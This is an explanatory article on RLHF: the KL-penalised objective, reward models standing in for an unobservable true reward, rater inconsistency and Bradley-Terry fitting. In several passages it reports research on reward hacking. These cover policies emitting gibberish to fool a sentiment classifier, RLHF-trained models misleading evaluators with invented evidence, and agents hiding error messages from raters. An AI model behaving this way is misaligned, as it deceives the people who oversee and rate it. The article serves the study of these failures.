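# Why the true reward in RLHF is unknown, and how reward models are built to stand in for it

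## How RLHF uses a reward function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, now usually a large language model, on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a formula for success, such as answering a question helpfully or summarising an article well. People say which of two or more outputs they prefer. Developers fit a scoring function, the reward model, to many such judgements, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly. The method became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

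Papers on RLHF often start from an ideal version of this procedure, in which the language model maximises a reward that measures what people really value. Nobody can observe that reward, so the fitted reward model takes its place, and the results depend heavily on how good a substitute it is.

### Prompts, responses and policies

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program draws one according to these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the complete text. So for any prompt x, such as a user's question, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses y. π(y|x) denotes the probability of response y given prompt x.

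Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores instead of correct answers. The system's rule for choosing actions is called a policy. When the method is applied to language models, the model is the policy, the prompt is the situation, and the whole response is the action. The basic setting is simpler than most in reinforcement learning because each episode consists of one prompt, one response, and one score.

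Training changes the policy a little at a time. To measure how far it has moved, developers keep a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training, called the reference policy, π_ref.

### The training pipeline

InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from its earlier model GPT-3, is a well-documented example of RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made the models with a team of about 40 contractors.

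The work began with supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The resulting model later served as the reference policy.

To produce the comparison labels, contractors then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking four responses yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so a contractor can provide many comparisons after reading a prompt once.

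The researchers then trained the reward model on these comparisons. They took the fine-tuned language model, removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and had the network output a single number, or score, instead. Training raised the score of the preferred response and lowered the score of the other. It used the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends on the difference between the two scores.

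The last stage was policy training, on about 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. The policy wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) made high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model stood in for people because training needs far more judgements than they could supply. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained their policy for two million episodes with at most 60,000 human labels.

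Developers can also repeat these stages by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, refitting the reward model and training the policy again. However, most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from the supervised models.

### Where the method came from

The modern form of RLHF dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), work at OpenAI and DeepMind on video games and simulated robots. The researchers showed people pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and asked which showed better behaviour. They fitted a neural network reward function to the answers while training the policy against it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment, and most tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of their time. About an hour was enough to teach a backflip, for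 which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand. Most of the tasks had a built-in score, which open-ended writing lacks, and the researchers hid it from the learner and used it afterwards to check the result.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Labellers chose the best of four continuations of a story excerpt. After the model was tuned with 5,000 such choices, people preferred its continuations to the original model's in 88% of cases when the goal was positive sentiment and in 86% when it was vivid description.

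*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons and a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size trained only by imitation. InstructGPT extended the approach to a wide range of instructions. Labellers preferred the outputs of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger.

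RLHF has since become one part of a longer process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised November 2026) divides the training after pretraining into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last covers domains where a program can check the answer. Preference tuning covers style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and is the stage where a learned reward model has to stand in for the real objective.

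### The objective

Written for the ideal case, the goal of policy training is to find the policy π that maximises

E[ r\*(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here r\*(x, y) is the true reward, the score that response y to prompt x would receive if the score captured exactly what the people concerned value. E is the average over prompts x from a fixed collection and responses y that the policy generates. Each response is weighted by how likely the policy is to produce it, so a policy does well on this term if the responses it tends to give are good.

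The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt its definition is

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where the sum runs over all responses; the objective then averages it over prompts. The logarithm compares a response's probability now with its probability before training, and the formula averages that quantity over the responses the policy now gives. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It becomes infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that the reference policy rules out altogether.

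KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ziegler and colleagues let their sentiment policy move 10 nats from the reference model on continuations of about 24 tokens. A typical continuation from the policy was therefore about 22,000 times more probable than under the reference model, or about one and a half times more probable per token.

The positive number β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the starting model. The larger β is, the better a response must be to justify raising its probability. When β is small, the policy can move almost any distance from the starting model to increase reward. In the summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. In the story experiments, they adjusted it during training to hold the divergence near a target.

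### The best policy in closed form

This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best policy is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r\*(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The rescaling constant, Z(x), is the sum of the products before rescaling.

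The proof takes a few lines. For one prompt the objective is the sum over responses of π(y|x) times the bracket r\*(x, y) − β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ). Since r\* equals β times the logarithm of exp(r\*/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm, and the whole expression becomes

β · log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term does not depend on π. The second is the negative of a divergence, so it is at most zero, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique best policy.

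Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, the exponentiated reward acts as the evidence, and the tuned policy is the posterior. On this reading, the penalty makes training an update of an existing distribution, whereas maximising reward alone would be a search for the single text with the highest reward.

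The closed form also implies that only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter. If every response to a prompt gained five points, the exponentials would all grow by the same factor, and the rescaling would cancel it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any amount that depends on the prompt alone, and uses the closed form to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

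### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. At β = 1, the exponentials of the rewards are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the best policy's probabilities for A, B and C.

| Response | True reward | Reference policy | Best policy, β = 2 | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
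|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.333 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| B | 1 | 0.333 | 0.307 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.186 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At β = 1, the average true reward rises from 1 to about 1.58, with a divergence of about 0.27 nats, so the objective is about 1.31. A policy that always answered A would have an average reward of 2, but its divergence would be log 3, or about 1.10 nats. Its objective would therefore be about 0.90, lower than the untrained policy's objective of 1.

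The reference probabilities matter as much as the rewards. If the reference policy gave A only 1% and split the rest evenly between B and C, the best policy at β = 1 would give A about 4% and B about 70%. Good responses that the reference policy rarely produces stay rare unless their reward is very high or β is very small.

This calculation is infeasible for real prompts because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10 to the power 113 possible continuations of 24 tokens. Developers instead approach the best policy by sampling responses and adjusting the policy with PPO or a similar algorithm. They subtract β · log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) from each response's score, which on average equals the KL penalty. The resulting policy can fall short of the optimum. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant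 gap after two million episodes, though more training largely closed it.

### Where a fitted model replaces the true reward

Everything so far has used r\*, but no one can run the procedure with r\*, so an estimate replaces it after the objective is stated and before it is optimised. Many papers make this switch in a single sentence. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) states the objective with r\*, notes that r\* is "typically not known in advance", and then substitutes an estimate from preference data, written r̂ (r-hat). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses r̂ in both the objective and the closed form from the start. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still gives the objective with the fitted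 model in it.

The algebra is valid for either function, but when the reward model is used, the closed form describes the best policy according to that model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "hope" that raising the average proxy reward will also raise the average true reward.

If the reward model in the three-response example swaps the scores of A and B, scoring A as 1 and B as 2, the policy that maximises the objective at β = 1 gives B a probability of 0.665 and A a probability of 0.245. The average score is still 1.58, so it doesn't reveal the error, but the average true reward is about 1.15. Training has improved the true reward by only about a quarter as much as the scores indicate.

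### What the KL term can and cannot do

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the policy's outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues had a third reason in their story task. They asked labellers to judge only style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

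The first reason would hold even with a perfect reward. Korbak and colleagues point out that a policy trained only to maximise reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or spreads it among responses tied for the highest score. A language model that can give only one response to each prompt has lost most of what it gained from pretraining.

The second reason for the penalty is that a policy can exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using as its reward a sentiment classifier, a program that estimates whether a text is positive. The policy learned to write strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. When they also rewarded variety in the output, the policy wrote different gibberish that scored about the same. Only keeping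 the policy close to a model of natural language ruled such strings out.

But the penalty depends only on the two policies' probabilities, not on which responses people value, so it works the same way whether the reward model's scores are right or wrong. If a reward model reverses the order of the three responses, giving C 2 points, B 1 and A 0, training with β = 1 lowers the average true reward from 1 to about 0.42. With β = 2 it falls only to about 0.68, and higher values of β bring it closer to 1 but never above it. A stronger penalty reduces the damage only by reducing the effect of training, so it would also shrink the gains from a good reward model.

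Ziegler and colleagues once caused something close to this reversal by accident, when a bug in their code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy sought the worst-rated continuations while staying close to natural language. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

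## Why the true reward cannot be observed

Researchers use "true reward", written r\*, to mean several different things, and the obstacle to observing it depends on which one they mean.

### What "true reward" can mean

Suppose a language model answers a programming question with a clear, friendly explanation and code with a hidden bug. Another answer is clumsily written, but its code works. Raters in a hurry often prefer the friendly answer.

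In the Bradley-Terry model, each response has a hidden utility that determines how often people choose it over another response. If the true reward is this hidden utility, the buggy answer has the higher reward because people choose it more often.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) instead defines the target as the evaluation a person would make after processing all the relevant information under the intended criterion. A rater with enough time to find the bug, which real raters rarely have, would reject the friendly answer, so the working code has the higher reward by this definition.

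When many people use a system, the true reward may mean an aggregate of their values. Some users would give up a little accuracy for a simpler explanation and others would not, so the score depends on how developers combine their views, and no method of combining them is neutral. Lambert's *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that no voting rule can turn individual rankings into a collective one while meeting a few basic fairness conditions.

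The true reward can also mean what developers intend the system to do. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) uses the term for what developers truly want the model to optimise, such as the correctness of a program. The paper distinguishes this from the ratings that people give under time pressure and from the automatic score used in training. Developers try to bring ratings closer to their intention by giving raters written instructions. For example, OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers pages of guidance on ranking responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

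The ideal objective would measure what the people concerned really value, which is closest to their considered judgement, or to an aggregate of those judgements where people differ.

### When a single utility function exists

Under any of these readings, a single number must express how good a response is. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a number can represent a person's preferences if they meet four conditions. The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a known probability, and a policy is a lottery over responses.

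- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: a person who prefers A to B still prefers A after someone mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

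If all four hold, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Only its zero point and its unit are arbitrary.

Completeness and transitivity are enough to rank a finite list of responses. RLHF also needs continuity and independence because its objective averages the reward over everything the policy might write. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy that gives responses worth 2 half the time and 0 the other half scores the same as one that always gives a response worth 1. Treating these policies as equal makes sense only if the sizes of the gaps between rewards are meaningful.

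Lambert argues that essentially none of these conditions holds in RLHF. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on context and wording, and can become intransitive when the options are complex. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case from sixty years of behavioural research. People may choose A over B in a direct comparison yet rate B higher, and they respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate". These findings undermine the axioms' assumption that a person has one preference between two options, however one asks.

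*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) focuses on completeness, the assumption that a person can always rank two options or judge them equal. Its example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. A person may be unable to call either option better, but this isn't the same as judging them equal. If they were equal, a slight improvement to one would settle the choice. Yet many people would find the choice just as hard if the risk of poverty fell a little, and no single number for each country can reproduce that pattern.

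### Whether there is a reward to find

Tan and colleagues conclude that utility functions at best approximate human preferences, and they also deny that preferences are the right starting point. In their account, people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or helpfulness, and a bare comparison leaves those reasons out. A model fitted to comparisons therefore has little information about what people would prefer when a new case calls for a different trade-off. They would limit reward learning to narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on a common scale. They would have a general assistant meet the standards of a good assistant, as negotiated and agreed on by the people affected.

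*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people hold preferences at several levels and over several time horizons, and that it is unclear which should have authority. Someone may want a quick answer now and also want to learn the subject. People also form their preferences partly by using AI systems, so a system could satisfy them by changing what they want.

A proxy may still be useful even if there is no exact reward function for it to approximate. A person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can represent, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible. Tan and colleagues themselves value reward functions as compact summaries of preferences. Developers can also test whether a proxy is useful without knowing r\*. For example, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred their trained model's summaries to human-written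 ones. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved on every benchmark tested when the preference data were well structured and verified. This is some evidence that better proxies can be built, though Lambert calls this kind of benchmark accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

The reply is strongest if departures from a single utility are random, because random errors tend to cancel over many labels. Ghafouri and colleagues present evidence that some are systematic. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be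 inconsistent. The researchers also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. They accept that when responses clearly differ in quality, many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, so their objection applies mainly to contested judgements about values.

### How consistently people judge

Even if a true reward exists, a person cannot simply report it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give three reasons: people may not see everything the AI did, may be unable to judge what they do see, and may have no access to their own values as a number. Asking people for comparisons eases the last problem, but their answers still vary.

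Preferences vary even within one person. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and favoured the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall rate could plausibly be ten points higher or lower.

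Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgements in existing datasets. In PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of those pairs (20%). One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms the equivalent figure was 240 of 673 pairs, but that count includes prompts the researchers thought deserved different ratings. Among prompts they judged equivalent in meaning, 29% of paired ratings differed by more than 15 points.

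How much people agree depends heavily on the task and on which samples the researchers discard. For *Omni-Reward* (2025), a small group of PhD students compared outputs using a written criterion for each case, but the researchers still dropped 15% of the samples because the students could not agree. *Omni-Reward* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 randomly chosen samples.

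*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher agreement for 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. The weighted Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.890. But this figure covers only the judgements left after filtering. The researchers collected three to five judgements per comparison, kept the three that agreed most closely, and excluded the comparison if even those were far apart.

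In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers kept only the three closest of up to five ratings and the vendor reviewed the annotations. Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless. Others may have come from people who valued different things, and a reward model trained on the remaining data can't learn from those ratings.

Agreement between raters is also weak evidence of accuracy when they make the same mistakes. Wen and colleagues asked programmers to judge whether model-written programs were correct. The programmers' judgements had a correlation of 0.63 with one another, but only 0.49 with actual correctness.

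### Errors that raters miss

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people catch errors in an AI agent's work. Thirty-six participants each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the researchers had planted a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. In the instructions, they warned participants, who could read the code, run it and question the agent, that the checks covered only basic functionality.

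Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Even self-described advanced programmers fixed only 57%, compared with 17% for beginners. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not. Rating chatbot responses is a different job, but it also requires people to notice errors that no one has pointed out. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise found that fluent writing strongly influenced evaluators, who had difficulty detecting logical contradictions.

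Raters' errors matter more once a policy is trained on their scores, because training may favour outputs whose flaws raters overlook. Wen and colleagues tested this with two language models of about seven billion parameters, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After RLHF, evaluators approved more of the outputs, but correctness barely changed.

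| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote less readable code, and its faulty programs often passed all the evaluators' tests.

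In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this was ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to 482, so the policy usually lacked the information it needed to answer. The reward models did not see the passage. When they reran the setting with the general reward model, they supplied the full passages, used a model that could handle longer texts and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose along with the reward.

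Their rerun covers one of the three settings and does not repeat the human study. It also does not isolate the cause, because withholding the text again in the new set-up lowered accuracy but did not bring back the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. Wen and colleagues replied that RLHF software commonly truncates long inputs, and that real raters cannot check long documents in the time they have. Wen and colleagues' measurements still show that people accepted more wrong outputs from these trained models. How often a well-built RLHF pipeline has the same effect remains unsettled.

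### Behaviour that raters never see

Careful raters can also misjudge behaviour when they can't see all of it. Lang and Forré describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically what happens when raters see only part of what an AI does. In one example, an agent is meant to install software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can suppress error messages, so if the log doesn't mention the installation, the agent may never have tried, or it may have failed and hidden the error.

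Suppose that not trying is worth 0, a failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −4. A rater who sees no error message and thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure expects a value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. The rater therefore prefers the log with no error message to the one with a visible error, and RLHF rewards the agent for hiding its failure. With these values, the rater would prefer the visible error only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 50%.

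Even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF in this setting learns the value that raters expect given what they see. Suppose the policy that looks best is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best. Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means that it leads raters to overestimate it more than they would overestimate the truly best policy. Overjustification means that it sacrifices real value to stop raters from underestimating it. The researchers compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting reporting on past work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

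Developers could correct for some of the errors in raters' comparisons if they knew exactly what raters believe about the behaviour they can't see. In four small simulations, a learner with that knowledge found the best policy three times and standard RLHF never did, though the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. Even with that knowledge, developers can remain uncertain about the true reward. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can learn only an average value for the two cases from comparisons. Lang and Forré suggest modelling raters' beliefs about broad features of the behaviour instead of every detail, but nobody has a full list of the features that people care about.

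### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often avoid these problems by using a program to compute the reward, either by comparing an answer with a known solution or by running code against tests. Nobody has to estimate this reward, and it does not vary with a rater's mood or attention. Wen and colleagues found that training on actual correctness made models more accurate, and that the models' remaining errors misled people far less often. Wang and colleagues contrast such tasks with writing an engaging story, where a program cannot easily verify creativity, pace or plot.

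A checkable reward is still a proxy for what developers want, because it covers only what the check tests. The automatic checks in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed all the hidden defects. Wen and colleagues used two easy tests as a programming reward that could be computed exactly, but the policy learned to pass them without its programs becoming more correct. Even thorough tests leave out qualities such as readability. Wang and colleagues asked their coding annotators to consider whether programs had enough comments and followed established style.

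Lambert gives the example of a request to describe the ocean entirely in lowercase letters. A program can check that every letter is lowercase, but not whether the description is good.

### Gold reward models

To study how far a proxy departs from the true reward, researchers need a case in which they know both. Christiano and colleagues used video games, where the built-in score served as the true reward. Open-ended writing has no built-in score, so experimenters substitute a gold reward model. This is a strong reward model, usually a large network fitted to human comparisons, whose score they treat as r\* for the duration of the experiment.

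The gold model scores pairs of responses, and the experimenters label the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They can instead draw the labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, to imitate noisy raters. They then fit a proxy reward model to these labels, train a policy against the proxy, and use the gold model to score the policy's responses. Since the labels cost little, the experimenters can vary the amount of data or the size of the proxy and measure how the gap between the proxy and gold scores changes.

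This method leaves out much of what makes human preferences hard to model. The gold model gives every response a single number, so its preferences are complete and transitive, and it gives the same text the same score every time. The proxy is usually a similar kind of network, perhaps built from the same pretrained model, which may make the gold model easier to imitate than a person. The gold model was also trained on human labels, so it can reproduce the raters' errors. If raters routinely miss a certain kind of bug, the gold model may not penalize it either, and a policy that learns to write such bugs will score well with both models.

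## Fitting a reward to comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model

Developers need an assumption about how people's choices relate to reward numbers in order to turn judgements such as "A is better than B" into a number for each response. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 to rate players from their wins and losses, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952.

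### From rewards to choice probabilities

Suppose each response has a fixed reward, and a rater perceives that reward plus a random error. The rater prefers A to B if r(A) + e_A is greater than r(B) + e_B, that is, if e_B − e_A is less than r(A) − r(B). How often this happens depends on the distribution of the errors.

The Bradley-Terry model follows if the errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. This is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−exp(−t)). The result is

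P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The derivation starts by fixing e_A at a value a. With d = r(A) − r(B), the rater then prefers A with probability exp(−exp(−(a + d))). Averaging over a, with the substitution u = exp(−a), gives the integral of exp(−u(1 + exp(−d))) over positive u, which equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A equal the difference in reward.

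In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe raters who each judge consistently but have a personal bias towards or against each response. The randomness in the labels comes from which rater happens to label the pair. They note that other explanations of the randomness lead to the same Bradley-Terry formula. For a single pair, the formula only requires the difference between the two responses' errors to have a logistic distribution. With three responses, however, the difference between the first and third errors must equal the first minus the second plus the second minus the third, and the sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic. Giving each response its own Gumbel error avoids this inconsistency.

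If the errors are Gaussian instead, the result is the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. If each error has standard deviation s, the probability of preferring A is Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / (s√2) ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two models nearly agree when the rewards are close and diverge when they are far apart. If s is set so that both models give 73% for a difference of 1, then at a difference of 5 the worse response wins about once in 150 comparisons under Bradley-Terry and about once in 1,000 under Thurstone.

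Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic form to its mathematical convenience and the fact that it fits data better. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical reason. Among all sets of win probabilities with the same average score for each item, the Bradley-Terry probabilities have the highest total entropy, so they add the least structure beyond those averages.

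### The loss and its gradient

Developers fit the rewards by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the reward function that makes the collected labels most probable. For a prompt x with preferred response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the rater's choice:

loss = −log σ(d), where d = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)

Training minimises the average of this loss over the preference data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to reward differences.

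The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters is

−(1 − σ(d)) · ∇( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Gradient descent moves the parameters against the gradient, which raises the preferred response's reward relative to the other's. The factor 1 − σ(d) is the probability the model assigned to the response the rater did not choose.

| Score difference d | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss | Weight 1 − σ(d) |
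|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 |

A pair that the reward model gets wrong by 4 points has about 55 times the weight of a pair that it gets right by 4 points. Once the model ranks most pairs correctly, the pairs it gets confidently wrong dominate the updates. Some of these are the model's mistakes and others are labelling errors, but the formula weights both the same way.

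Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *When Distance Distracts* that the size of an update depends on both the weight 1 − σ(d) and how differently the network represents the two responses. A reward model usually computes its score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final layer. For the weights in that sum, the size of the gradient is exactly 1 − σ(d) times the distance between the two responses' final-layer representations. A correct program and a copy with one wrong line have similar representations, so the pair produces a weak update even when the model ranks them wrongly.

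Xie and colleagues measured this on RewardBench, a collection of test comparisons for reward models. The reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the smallest gradients. Giving more weight to pairs with close representations and less to pairs with distant ones improved performance on the reasoning category by more than 5%.

### A worked fit

The three responses from the earlier example, A, B and C, have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose raters compare each pair 100 times, and A beats B 73 times, B beats C 73 times, and A beats C 88 times.

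The fit starts with all three rewards at 0, so the model predicts that each response wins 100 of its 200 comparisons. A actually won 161, B won 100 and C won 39. The upward push on each response's reward equals its actual wins minus its predicted wins, which is 61 for A, 0 for B and −61 for C. The first step therefore raises A's reward, leaves B's unchanged and lowers C's.

The steps stop when every response's predicted total matches its actual total. With C held at 0, this happens when B is about 0.995 and A is about 1.991, which are almost exactly the true rewards. The model then predicts 73.0, 73.0 and 88.0 wins for the three pairs.

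These counts were chosen to match the true probabilities, but real samples would vary. Even with 300 votes on only three responses, the standard error of the gap between A and B is about 0.19, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6 to 1.4.

With three responses, the model has only two independent reward gaps to fit three frequencies. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the log-odds add up, and the model implies that A beats C about 88% of the time. If raters instead preferred A to C only 73% of the time, no set of rewards would match all three frequencies. The restriction tightens as the number of responses grows. Ten responses have 45 pairwise probabilities, which the model describes with nine free numbers.

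### What perfect data leave open

Even if raters compared every pair so often that developers knew every preference probability exactly, several reward functions would still fit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes this ambiguity in general terms. It treats a source of data as a function that turns a reward function into observations. The source's invariances are the changes to the reward that leave those observations the same, so no amount of extra data from that source can resolve them. An invariance is harmless if it also leaves the outcome of the reward's intended use unchanged.

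Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 have the same differences as 2, 1 and 0, so they predict the same choices. Because raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have a different constant. The constants don't change the ideal policy, but because of them, a score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen comparisons, its calibration and its effect on later training, not by its raw scores. Theoretical work can fix the constants by convention. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) requires the rewards for each prompt to sum to zero.

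Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best in tasks with many steps. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but each step now earns a point, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. A constant cannot change the best policy when the whole response counts as a single action.

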